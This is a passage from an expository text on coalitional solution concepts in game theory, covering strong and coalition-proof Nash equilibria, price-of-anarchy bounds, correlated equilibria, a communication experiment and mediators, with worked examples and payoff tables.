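times the welfare of any k-strong equilibrium. For 101 players, this is 200 if pairs can deviate, 20 for coalitions of up to 11 and 2 for coalitions of any size. Nash equilibria have no such bound, because everyone may be using a different app.

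To derive the bound, we take any group of $k$ players and remove them from the group one at a time, as in the proof for fair cost sharing. Each time, we remove a player who would not gain if everyone still in the group switched to their optimal choices. This player's current payoff is at least what the others still in the group would contribute to it in the optimum. Adding up these contributions counts each friendship within the group once, when the first of the two friends is removed, but in the optimum it would add to both friends' payoffs. The group's current total payoff is therefore at least half of what its members would get from one another in the optimum. A random group of $k$ that includes a given player also includes a given friend of theirs with probability $(k-1)/(n-1)$, so averaging over all groups gives the bound.

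Directing a few players can work better than letting everyone form small groups. Rahn and Schäfer show that if a coordinator fixes the choices of $k$ suitable players, the optimal welfare is at most $n/k$ times the welfare of any Nash equilibrium among the rest. When the coordinator directs 11 of 101 players, this bound is about 9, compared with 20 for small groups.

### Batteries that have to work together

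In other games, the required coalition size doesn't depend on the number of players. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies households that use batteries to buy surplus energy and sell it later. The households know the price at each time step in advance, and social welfare is the total amount of energy that reaches people who need it. With $T$ time steps, whatever the prices are, the worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the optimum if coalitions have at most $T - 2$ members.

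For example, suppose there are four time steps and three houses in a row. The first house has a unit of surplus energy at the first step, and the last house needs it at the fourth. The power lines can carry energy from the first house to the second only at step two, and from the second to the third only at step three. Each house's battery must therefore store the energy for one interval. If nobody charges a battery, no two owners can gain by charging theirs, because the energy reaches a buyer only if all three do.

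If prices rise over time and coalitions of $T - 1$ owners can form, the optimum is at most $T$ times the welfare of any equilibrium. A new delivery crosses at most $T - 1$ intervals between time steps, so it needs at most $T - 1$ batteries. Because prices rise, all their owners would profit from it, so in equilibrium any additional delivery must displace energy that some battery is already storing. Each unit delivered in equilibrium occupies at most one battery per interval, so it can block at most $T - 1$ other units.

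Larger coalitions can't improve this by much. Suppose there is only one battery, and surplus and demand alternate from step to step. The battery could make a delivery every two steps, but its owner earns more by buying at the first step and selling as late as possible. Welfare is then about $2/T$ of the optimum, and no coalition without the owner can change that. Krogmann and colleagues also show that for some rising prices there is no Nash equilibrium, so the bound of $T$ applies only where a $(T-1)$-strong equilibrium exists.

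### When everyone has the same goal

In a common-interest game, all players want to maximise social welfare, so the optimum is a k-strong equilibrium for every $k$. Coalitions still matter because players can get stuck at a worse profile that no small group can improve. Engineers face this problem when they design robots or vehicles that can each communicate with only a few others.

*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact worst-case ratio of equilibrium welfare to optimal welfare in games where agents choose resources. A higher ratio is better, and 1 is ideal.

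Their method compares an equilibrium with the optimum by counting, for each resource, the agents who use it only in the equilibrium, only in the optimum or in both. Welfare depends only on these counts, so a game can be summarised by the total value of the resources with each combination of counts. With 20 agents, there are 1,770 combinations.

A linear program then finds the totals that maximize welfare at the optimum relative to welfare at the equilibrium. For each group size up to $k$, one constraint requires that switching to the optimal choices not raise welfare on average over all groups of that size. Averaging doesn't weaken the result, because any solution can be turned into a symmetric game in which all groups of the same size face the same situation.

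In covering games, a resource counts fully as soon as one agent uses it. For $n$ agents, the program's solution is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n-k-1}.$$

To illustrate the formula, suppose three guards each watch two sites worth 1 each. In an alternative plan, each guard takes over one site from each of the others and also watches a new site. A guard who switches alone leaves two sites unwatched and gains one new site, so the current plan is stable if a new site is worth at most 2. If two guards switch together, each takes over one of the other's sites, so they leave only two sites unwatched and gain two new ones. The current plan is then stable against pairs only if a new site is worth at most 1. If all three switch, no site is left unwatched. In the worst case, the guards watch sites worth 6 out of a possible 12 if they act alone, and 6 out of a possible 9 if pairs can form.

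For 20 agents, the guaranteed share of optimal welfare is:

| Largest group | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | 50% | 51% | 56% | 66% | 79% | 95% | 100% |

Each increase in group size helps more than the one before. Going from single agents to pairs adds 1.4 percentage points, while going from groups of 19 to groups of 20 adds 5. On unrelated machines, by contrast, most of the improvement comes soon after coalitions reach the minimum useful size.

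Larger groups also need more computation. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023), groups of $k$ agents take turns choosing their best joint response. If each agent has $m$ options, the worst-case number of welfare comparisons grows in proportion to at most

$$m^n \left(\frac{1}{1-1/m}\right)^k.$$

With ten options, each increase in $k$ raises this bound by only about 11%. But the bound is already enormous for single agents, so it is a poor guide to the computation needed in practice. One round in which every group of $k$ agents has a turn takes $\binom{n}{k}m^k$ comparisons. For 25 agents with ten options each, that is 250 for single agents, 30,000 for pairs and about 5.3 billion for groups of five.

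Ferguson and colleagues also simulated 25 agents with up to ten options each, using groups of one to five. Larger groups reached high welfare much more often, but smaller groups reached moderate welfare with fewer comparisons.

Drivers who share a goal can still need to coordinate. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, consider drivers who all want to minimise total travel time. If delays grow linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is 3 when these drivers choose routes individually, compared with 2.5 when selfish drivers do. An altruistic driver may stay on a bad route because leaving it would delay others, even though everyone would benefit if several drivers moved together. The worst case improves as the groups that can coordinate get larger.

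### Ignoring small gains

In an $\alpha$-approximate strong equilibrium, no coalition can deviate so that every member's payoff rises by more than a factor of $\alpha$. In games where players minimize costs, no coalition can deviate so that every member's cost falls by more than that factor. With $\alpha = 1$, this is an ordinary strong equilibrium. A higher $\alpha$ makes sense if changing strategy takes some effort, and one can combine this approximation with a limit on coalition size.

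A small allowance is sometimes enough to make an outcome stable. In the earlier cost-sharing game, the shared route collapses because players nine and ten leave it to save about 1%. If players ignore savings of less than 2%, everyone stays and the optimum is stable. The prisoner's dilemma needs a much larger allowance because defecting from mutual cooperation raises a player's payoff from 0.6 to 1, so cooperation is stable only if $\alpha$ is at least 5/3.

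These factors depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If both prisoners received an extra 10 in every outcome, defecting would raise a payoff from 10.6 to 11, a gain of less than 4%, even though their incentives would be the same. The concept is therefore most meaningful for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel times or bills.

Rahn and Schäfer proved that $\alpha = 2$ guarantees existence in their coordination games for coalitions of any size. If every member of a coalition more than doubles their payoff, the coalition gains more than its previous total. Outsiders can lose at most what they were getting from the members, which is no more than the members' previous total because neighbours receive equal payoffs from each other. Social welfare therefore rises with every such deviation, so the deviations must eventually stop.

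If $\alpha$ is below 2, deviations can cycle, though an equilibrium may still exist. If the network of neighbours is a tree and players care only about matching their neighbours, an exact strong equilibrium always exists. But a single loop in the network can rule out even an approximate equilibrium against deviations by pairs if $\alpha$ is below about 1.618. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (2014) gives an efficient way to compute a 2-approximate strong equilibrium with good social welfare in a related game that may have no exact strong equilibrium.

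Ignoring small gains also makes more bad outcomes stable. The bound for coordination games becomes $2\alpha(n-1)/(k-1)$, so with $\alpha = 2$ and coalitions of any size, the optimum can be four times as good as the equilibrium, rather than twice as good.

Job scheduling games always have exact strong equilibria, but the approximation is still useful for measuring how vulnerable simpler assignments are to coalitions. *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (Feldman and Tamir, 2009) shows that on $m$ identical machines, no coalition can deviate from a Nash equilibrium so that every member's load falls by more than a factor of $2m/(m+1)$, which is always below 2.

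This is because a coalition can drop any members whom the others don't need, and those who remain only exchange places among the machines they already use. If all their loads fell by a factor of more than $2m/(m+1)$, so would the highest load on those machines. That is impossible, because the highest load in a Nash equilibrium is at most $2m/(m+1)$ times the lowest possible.

A better assignment comes from placing the jobs from largest to smallest, each on the machine with the lowest load so far. The same argument gives a factor of $4/3 - 1/(3m)$, or about 1.22 for three machines. This assignment takes little computation to find, whereas finding the one with the smallest sorted list of loads is hard.

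### Fixed groups

Partition equilibrium, which Feldman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2009, assumes that the players already belong to separate groups, such as families or firms. Only these groups may deviate. A deviation counts if it helps at least one member and hurts none, as in super strong equilibrium. Each member still cares about their own payoff, whereas in some other models each group maximises its total payoff.

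The game with three equal jobs on two machines has no super strong equilibrium, but it has a partition equilibrium. Suppose the first two owners form a group and use different machines, while the third owner is alone and shares a machine with one of them. The group can't help the member who shares without hurting the other, and the third owner would face a load of 2 on either machine, so the assignment is stable.

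In resource selection games, each player picks one resource, whose cost depends on how many players use it. Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate proved in 2010 that, for every division of the players into groups, these games have a partition equilibrium that is also a Nash equilibrium. Other games may have no partition equilibrium. For example, when every group has only one member, a partition equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, and the penalty kick has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

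The groups must also be separate, but people often belong to several. The partner game has a stable outcome if only two of the three pairs can deviate, even though those pairs share a member, but it has none if all three can.

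## Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. But the switch would not last, because each of them would then defect again. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, propose a concept that ignores such deviations. They assume that players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, and so does any plan to break it.

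### From one player to many

The definition starts with small games and works up to large ones. With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if the player has nothing better. With two, a profile is coalition-proof if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. For $n$ players, *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) restates the original definition in two steps:

1. A profile $s$ is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $B$ smaller than the whole group, the members' part $s_B$ is coalition-proof in the game they play when everyone else keeps to $s$.
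2. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile gives every player a strictly higher payoff.

The first step refers only to games with fewer players, so the definition is not circular.

Suppose the players agree on a strategy profile in a room, then commit to their strategies and leave one by one. Those still in the room may talk again and change their plans, alone or together, but cannot influence anyone who has left. The agreement is coalition-proof if, for every order of departure, no group left in the room would switch to a new plan that would itself survive the remaining departures.

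Moreno and Wooders (1996) show in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that coalition-proofness can also be defined in terms of deviations. A joint deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group of the deviators has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. For example, a deviation by two players is self-enforcing if neither would then gain by changing strategy alone. A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation from which every member gains.

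A deviation counts only if every member of the coalition gains strictly. Also counting deviations that leave some members indifferent can only remove strong equilibria, but it can add coalition-proof equilibria as well as remove them. It can add one because a deviation that used to rule out a profile may no longer be self-enforcing, now that some of its members can make a further deviation that did not count before.

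### Prisoners and partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof, because either player would undo a joint move to cooperation.

The partner game, by contrast, has no coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies. Whichever pair forms, two players can gain by forming another, and neither would then switch alone, because the new profile is also a Nash equilibrium. If no pair forms, some player can form one by changing only their own strategy.

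The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium in mixed strategies either. In any mixed Nash equilibrium, at least one player expects less than 1. Suppose it is player 3. Players 2 and 3 can again both gain by naming each other, which gives player 3 a payoff of 1. This deviation lasts because player 3 would not gain by switching to player 1, their preferred partner. Player 3 could have named player 1 in the original equilibrium, with the same chance of success, and still expected less than 1 there.

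### What the weaker test allows

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, as Andelman and colleagues note, because coalition-proofness rules out only some of the deviations that strong equilibrium rules out. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the converse is false and that a coalition-proof equilibrium may be inefficient.

A coalition-proof equilibrium can be inefficient even when a better outcome would need no enforcement. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms that may each enter a market with room for only one. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both enter, each gets −2, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and expects −0.5. This is coalition-proof, because in each of the other two equilibria one firm gets only −1. The original definition doesn't allow the firms to agree to toss a single coin to decide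 which of them enters, even though each would then expect 0 and neither would want to ignore the result.

Being able to talk can also make players worse off. Xue's *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (1999) discusses an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which two players play the following game twice.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
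| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, payoffs of 4 each and 2 each come from Nash equilibria, but payoffs of 5 each do not. The players could still agree to take 5 each in the first round, then 4 each in the second if both complied and 2 each otherwise. A player who complies earns 5 + 4 = 9, while one who cheats earns 6 + 2 = 8.

If the players can talk between rounds, however, they will not carry out the punishment, because both prefer 4 to 2. Cheating then earns 6 + 4 = 10, so the agreement fails. The best they can do is take 4 each in both rounds, for a total of 8.

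### Existence, with and without correlated play

With two players and finitely many pure strategies, a coalition-proof equilibrium always exists if the players may randomise. A Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is coalition-proof, because any other Nash equilibrium that was better for both players would have a higher total. With three players, there may be no coalition-proof equilibrium, as in the partner game.

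Having a trusted party draw a pair at random does not always solve the problem. If each pair forms a third of the time, everyone expects 1, exactly what a player gets from their less preferred partner. But in a game by Einy and Peleg, a preferred partner is worth 3 and the other 2, and Moreno and Wooders prove that no correlated strategy in this game is coalition-proof.

The payoffs never add up to more than 5, so the worst-off player expects at most 5/3. Suppose this is player 1. Player 3 likes player 1 best, so the two can agree to name each other, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 3 a payoff of 3. Both gain, because player 3 could already expect 3 only if always paired with player 1, who would then already expect 2. Player 3 now has the highest possible payoff and no reason to deviate. Player 1 could name player 2 instead, but could also have done so under the original plan,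 for a payoff of at most 5/3.

Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that such an equilibrium may also not exist for coarse correlated play, where players must decide whether to deviate before the draw. In their example, each of three players votes for a ranking of the three. If at least two votes agree, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none.

Allowing correlated play therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium. It can add or remove one, because it makes both more agreements and more deviations possible. The two firms' mixed equilibrium is no longer coalition-proof once they can toss a shared coin. In a three-player version of matching pennies, which Moreno and Wooders also tested in the laboratory, a coalition-proof agreement exists only if players can correlate their choices.

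### Why should only the deviators reconsider?

After a coalition deviates, the definition lets only smaller groups of its members deviate again. Outsiders cannot respond, and a deviator cannot team up with an outsider. Xue uses a three-player game to show why this restriction matters.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original agreement** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **After players 1 and 2 deviate** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
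| **After player 3 responds** | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Neither player 1 nor player 2 would undo the deviation alone, so it counts as self-enforcing and the original agreement is not coalition-proof. But player 3 gains by responding, which leaves player 1 worse off than under the original agreement. Player 1 would not join the deviation if they foresaw this response.

The restriction makes sense if outsiders have already committed to their strategies or do not learn of the deviation in time. It therefore suits sealed bids better than open negotiations, where anyone can react to a new proposal.

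Xue takes a second example, about foresight, from Michael Chwe. The only coalition-proof equilibrium gives each of the three players a payoff of 2. Players 1 and 2 could deviate together to get 3 each. Player 1 would then want to change strategy again, which would raise both their payoffs to 4. Coalition-proofness rules out the first deviation because player 1 would deviate again, even though the second deviation benefits both players.

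Player 1 has a better reason to hesitate. Once both players have 4, player 2 can switch and get 5, leaving player 1 with 0. The definition excludes this switch because player 1 made the second deviation alone, which makes player 2 an outsider. It therefore gives a sensible result in this game, but for a poor reason.

Under Xue's alternative, negotiation-proof equilibrium, any coalition can object openly to the current proposal, whether or not its members took part in the previous objection. Players look ahead to the Nash equilibrium where the objections will end. In the game in the table, both the original agreement and the final outcome are negotiation-proof.

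This test can reject a strong equilibrium, so it is not simply a weaker one. In another of Xue's games, a strong equilibrium gives each player 2. Players 1 and 2 can move to an outcome that still gives them 2 each but leaves player 3 with nothing. Player 3 then responds to get 1, which raises the other two players' payoffs to 3 and 4.

Every finite game with a Nash equilibrium in the strategies considered has an equilibrium that satisfies a weaker version of Xue's concept, but this version may predict very little. In a game with three equilibria and a cycle of preferences like that of the partner game, all three equilibria satisfy it.

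Other replies differ in what they assume outsiders know. In Chakravorti and Kahn's, as described by Xue, deviators may recruit outsiders who have not heard about the earlier plan. The recruits are suspicious, so they join only if anything the new group might do to hurt them would also hurt one of their recruiters. In Joseph Greenberg's version, all objections are public and any coalition may make the next one. The players may then settle on a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium, so they need contracts to enforce it. *The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (Ismail, 2018) also lets players regroup and adjust their strategies after a deviation, in a framework for games with several moves.

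### Prices and other strategic complements

The objection is weaker when any profitable joint deviation would break down because one of the deviators would then change strategy alone. Milgrom and Roberts call an equilibrium with this property strongly coalition-proof. They study games with strategic complements, in which a higher choice by one player makes the others want to choose higher too.

Price competition is a typical case. Suppose three firms have no production costs, and each sells $12 - 2p + q$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ is the average of its rivals' prices. A firm's best price is $(12 + q)/4$, so in the only Nash equilibrium every firm charges 4 and earns 32. If all three charged 6, each would earn 36, so the equilibrium is not strong. But any firm could then cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5. Two firms can't sustain higher prices either, because if the third charges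 4, their only equilibrium is to charge 4 as well.

Moreno and Wooders summarise two theorems by Milgrom and Roberts about games with strategic complements. If such a game has only one Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is also the only strongly coalition-proof one. If the game has several Nash equilibria and each player benefits when others choose higher strategies, the highest Nash equilibrium is the only strongly coalition-proof one.

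For games with finitely many strategies, Moreno and Wooders derive these results from a more general argument. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative is better whatever the others do. They remove all such strategies, then any that become dominated in the smaller game, and so on. If a joint deviation used a strategy that this process removes, one of the deviators would gain by switching again alone. A lasting deviation by two or more players can therefore use only the strategies that remain. So if one of the remaining profiles is at least as good for every player as all the others, it is coalition-proof. In particular, if only one profile remains, it is coalition-proof.

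### When it coincides with strong equilibrium

In some games, the coalition-proof and strong Nash equilibria are the same. Le Breton, Konishi and Weber (1996), in *Equivalence of strong and coalition-proof Nash equilibria in games without spillovers*, look for conditions under which this happens in games where a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on who else chooses it. The crucial property is that a player's payoff always changes in the same direction when more people choose the same strategy.

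Messaging apps show why this helps. Suppose each player cares only about who uses the same app and always welcomes more users. If some coalition can gain by deviating, so can one whose members all move to the same app. Take the smallest such group. If some of its members then wanted to switch to another app, they could have moved there directly. They would have found at least as many users there, because nobody would have left that app first. These members would form a smaller group that gains, which contradicts the choice of the smallest. The smallest group's deviation therefore lasts, so a profile that is not a strong equilibrium is not coalition-proof either.

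### Auctions with a menu of offers

Coalition-proofness also guarantees efficiency in the auctions studied in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986). Each bidder states how much they would pay for each possible outcome, and the seller picks the outcome that brings in the most money. The bidders know one another's values. The same model covers lobbyists who promise rewards to an official depending on the official's decision.

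Suppose two bidders, A and B, compete for two plots of land. The last two columns show the offers in the efficient equilibrium.

| | Value to A | Value to B | A's offer | B's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plot 1** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Plot 2** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Both plots** | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The best allocation gives plot 1 to A and plot 2 to B, for a total value of 12. But the bidders are also in a Nash equilibrium if each offers 7 for both plots and nothing for either alone. A then gets both plots and a net gain of 1, B gets nothing, and the total value is 8. Neither bidder has a reason to offer money for a single plot if the other does not.

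If both bidders switch together to the offers in the table, the seller gets 3 whether it divides the plots or sells both to one bidder. The seller breaks ties in favor of the highest total value, so A gets plot 1 and B gets plot 2. A's gain rises to 5 and B's to 4. The new offers are also a Nash equilibrium, so neither bidder gains by then changing its offers alone, and the first equilibrium is not coalition-proof. The seller receives 3 instead of 7 but cannot block the deviation, because only the bidders can form coalitions.

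Bernheim and Whinston call the offers in the table truthful. Each of A's offers is A's value for the outcome minus 5, and each of B's is B's value minus 4, or zero if the result is negative. When all bidders make truthful offers, the outcome that brings in the most money also has the highest total value. Bernheim and Whinston prove that truthful equilibria always exist, that all of them are coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium leads to an efficient outcome.

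With three bidders, deviations by pairs matter too. Suppose an official chooses between three projects. The first is worth 10 to each bidder. The second is worth 16 to bidder 1 and 13 to bidder 2, and the third is worth 13 to bidder 3. In one Nash equilibrium, bidder 2 offers 13 for the second project, bidder 3 offers 13 for the third and bidder 1 offers nothing. The official picks the second, so bidder 1 gains 16 and the others gain nothing. The three bidders can't all gain more, because bidder 1 already has the highest possible gain. But bidders 2 and 3 can each offer 3 for the first project and 6 for their own favourite. The official then picks the first project, and bidders 2 and 3 gain 7 each.

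Economists have used the concept in many other settings. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, apply it to oligopoly, to firms trying to keep a rival out of the market, and to social choice. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) adapts it to a sender who decides what to reveal to a receiver. The coalitions are groups of possible sender types, such as sellers with better or worse products. An equilibrium fails if some types could announce a new strategy that would make them all better off, given how the receiver would respond.

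### The worst coalition-proof equilibrium

A counterpart to the strong price of anarchy uses the worst coalition-proof equilibrium instead of the worst strong equilibrium. When both ratios are defined, the counterpart is at least as high as the strong price of anarchy, because every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. It is never higher than the price of anarchy, because every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

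The new ratio is also defined in some games that have no strong equilibrium, such as the cost-sharing network with five points in a row, where the price of anarchy is 1.25. This game has two players and a unique Nash equilibrium, which is therefore coalition-proof. The new ratio is then also 1.25, so talking without making binding commitments does not help these players.

For job scheduling on two unrelated machines, Andelman and colleagues proved that a strong equilibrium has at most twice the optimal makespan. They remark that the proof "seems to carry over" to coalition-proof equilibria, and it does. Let $T$ be the optimal makespan. With two machines, every optimal assignment is a strong equilibrium. If both machines had loads above $T$, all the job owners would gain by switching to an optimal assignment, and no group would then want to leave it. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, one machine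 must therefore have a load of at most $T$. If the other had a load above $2T$, an optimal assignment would put at least one of its jobs on the first machine. That job's owner could reduce the load they face to at most $2T$ by moving there alone. So neither load can be above $2T$.

For $m$ machines, Andelman and colleagues only conjecture a bound of about $3m - 1$ times the optimum. Their idea is that the deviators could settle on a strong equilibrium among themselves. Combined with Fiat and colleagues' proof for strong equilibria, this idea gives a bound of $m$ times the optimum.

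In that proof, if one machine's load is more than $T$ above the next one's, the owners of all the jobs on that machine and any busier ones gain by switching to the optimal assignment. They also all gain if they instead choose the assignment with the smallest sorted list of loads, given where the outsiders' jobs are, because its highest load is no higher. No smaller group of them can then gain by moving again, because that would make the list even smaller.

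The deviation therefore lasts. The same change works for the proof's other deviation, in which all the owners move because every load is above $T$. The rest of the proof is unaffected, so the makespan of a coalition-proof equilibrium is at most $mT$. Some strong equilibria reach this bound, so the worst-case ratio is exactly $m$ for both concepts.

This argument works because any group of deviating owners has a strong equilibrium to settle on. In fair cost sharing, a group may have no strong equilibrium, as in the five-point network. The harmonic bound for strong equilibria therefore does not automatically extend to coalition-proof equilibria.

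## Correlated strategies, mediators and contracts

The replacements so far keep the game as it is and disregard some deviations. Another approach adds something to the game, such as a shared random draw, a third party who can act for the players, or an enforceable contract. This can create a strong equilibrium when the original game has none.

### What a coalition knows when it deviates

In a correlated strategy, a trusted party draws a profile $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$ and privately tells each player their own part, which they are free to ignore. How well the strategy resists coalitions depends on when coalition members talk and what they tell each other.

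Moreno and Wooders picture the instructions as sealed envelopes. Before opening them, the members of a coalition may send their envelopes to a second party, who reads them all and sends back new instructions, possibly chosen at random. The coalition's plan can therefore use everything its members were told, but nothing that outsiders were told. Write $\eta(a_B \mid b_B)$ for the probability that the second party replaces the instructions $b_B$ to coalition $B$ with $a_B$. If the outsiders obey, the new probability of profile $a$ is

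$$\mu'(a) = \sum_{b_B} \mu(b_B, a_{-B})\, \eta(a_B \mid b_B).$$

The original plan is a strong correlated equilibrium if no coalition has a plan $\eta$ that raises every member's expected payoff. In the coarse version, a coalition must commit before it sees any instructions, so $\eta$ can't depend on $b_B$. Every strong correlated equilibrium is therefore also a strong coarse correlated equilibrium.

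The converse fails in the partner game, where player 1 prefers player 2, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. A preferred partner is worth 2 and the other is worth 1. Suppose the trusted party picks one of the three pairs with equal probability and tells its members to name each other, while a coin toss decides whom the remaining player should name. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.

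Players 1 and 2 can't both improve on this by committing in advance. Player 2 gets at most 1 from naming player 1, and expects exactly 1 from naming player 3, who names player 2 half the time. The same argument applies to the other pairs. A single player can't gain either, and all three can't gain together because their payoffs never add up to more than 3. So the game has a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, although it has no strong Nash equilibrium.

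Now suppose players 1 and 2 share the instructions in their envelopes. If player 1 was told to name player 3, and player 2 was told to name player 1, the draw must have paired players 1 and 3. Players 1 and 2 can then name each other instead, which raises their payoffs from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. This happens one time in six, and they can obey their instructions otherwise, so both gain on average. Whatever the trusted party tells the player left out, some pair can gain in this way, and the game has no strong correlated equilibrium.

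Einy and Peleg (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria*, instead assume that a coalition forms only after its members have read their own instructions. Moreno and Wooders compare coalitions formed before and after this point in a game where two players each either yield or push. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both push. If only one pushes, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose a draw gives equal probability to the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, so that each player expects 5. Before the draw, both would prefer a plan in which they both yield with probability 1/2 and each pushes alone with probability 1/4, because each would then expect 5.25. But a player who has already been told to push expects 7 and won't discuss a new plan.

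The better draw is coalition-proof under Moreno and Wooders's definition. It is not a strong correlated equilibrium, because the players could agree to both yield and get 6 each, even though each would then want to push.

### Three-player matching pennies

Moreno and Wooders's main example has a strong correlated equilibrium. In this game, three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win 1 each and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose 1 each and player 3 wins 2.

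The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 show the same side and player 3 shows the other, so players 1 and 2 would both win by switching together. In the third, everyone tosses a fair coin. All three then match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 lose 0.5 each on average. If they both always showed heads, they would match player 3 half the time and break even. So none of the three equilibria is strong.

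The game has a strong correlated equilibrium in which one fair coin determines what players 1 and 2 both show, and player 3 tosses another. Each player's expected payoff is 0. Player 1 or player 2 would lose for certain by breaking the match, and player 3 does equally well with either side. Players 1 and 2 can't gain together, because their envelopes contain no information about player 3's coin. Neither of them can gain jointly with player 3, because player 3 wins only when they lose.

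It is also the only such equilibrium. In any equilibrium of this kind, players 1 and 2 must expect at least 0, because they could toss one coin and both show the result. Player 3 must also expect at least 0, because player 3 could toss a separate coin. Since the payoffs add up to 0, everyone expects exactly 0, and all three match half the time. Player 3 must show each side half the time, because otherwise players 1 and 2 would always show the likelier side.

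When told to show heads, player 3 must be at least as likely to face two tails as two heads, and the reverse holds when told to show tails. So the outcomes in which players 1 and 2 match each other but not player 3 must be at least as likely as those in which all three match. They therefore account for all of the other half of the probability, and players 1 and 2 always match. Each of the four possible outcomes then has probability 1/4.

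### The prisoner's dilemma again

Even with shared randomness, the prisoner's dilemma has no strong coarse correlated equilibrium, and therefore no strong correlated equilibrium. A player who is ever told to cooperate would gain by committing to defect, and if both players always defect, both would gain by committing together to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues give a similar proof and look instead for the correlated strategy with the smallest incentive to deviate. The efficiency bounds from coalitional smoothness cover correlated play, but only in games where one of these equilibria exists.

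### What people did when they could talk

Players can sometimes correlate their choices without a trusted party. Moreno and Wooders return to the two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm's expected payoff is −1/2. Suppose each firm first announces "enter" with probability 3/4. If exactly one announces "enter", both act as announced. Otherwise, each enters with probability 1/2. This raises each firm's expected payoff to −5/16, even though the announcements are not binding.

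Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, tested whether conversation leads to correlated play. Each of 69 groups played three-player matching pennies once. The players, Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same figure, Blue and Red earned \$7.50 each. Otherwise White earned \$15.

Before choosing, the players exchanged typed messages for 15 minutes. Each player could write privately to either of the others or publicly to both. They didn't know who was in their group, and the experimenters monitored the messages to keep the players anonymous. This prevented players from promising side payments or from punishing someone later for breaking an agreement.

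| | Observed | Strong correlated equilibrium | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Pure Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue and Red chose the same figure** | 86% (59 of 69) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **All three chose the same figure** | 45% (31 of 69) | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Only the strong correlated equilibrium, which is also the game's only coalition-proof correlated equilibrium, comes close on both measures. The ten groups in which Blue and Red differed still contradict it, so Moreno and Wooders allowed for mistakes. They assumed that each player picks a figure at random with a fixed probability, which they estimated at about 16%. With this allowance, the data were consistent with the strong correlated equilibrium but not with any mixture of the Nash equilibria.

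The transcripts explain most of the failures. In four groups, Blue or Red proposed a last-minute change, and in three, someone chose a different figure from the one agreed. In the conversation that Moreno and Wooders print, Red wrote "let's pick the circle", Blue agreed, and Red then chose the square. (White had also chosen the square, so keeping to the circle wouldn't have helped them.)

The failures became less common with practice. In five further sessions, 60 people each played three times with different partners. Blue and Red differed in two of the 20 first rounds and one of the 40 later ones.

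This is strong evidence that people who can talk privately do not choose independently. It is weaker evidence about whether they keep agreements they would like to break, because Blue and Red always earned the same amount and had no reason to betray each other. The experiment also couldn't test the predictions of strong Nash or coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, since the game has neither.

### Handing the move to a mediator

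In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need more than advice to cooperate. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed a mediator who can play on behalf of anyone who agrees to it. Players who don't agree choose for themselves. The mediator follows rules that everyone knows in advance, and can act differently depending on who has agreed.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both join. If only one joins, the mediator defects for that player. The new game has three options for each player:

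| | Join | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

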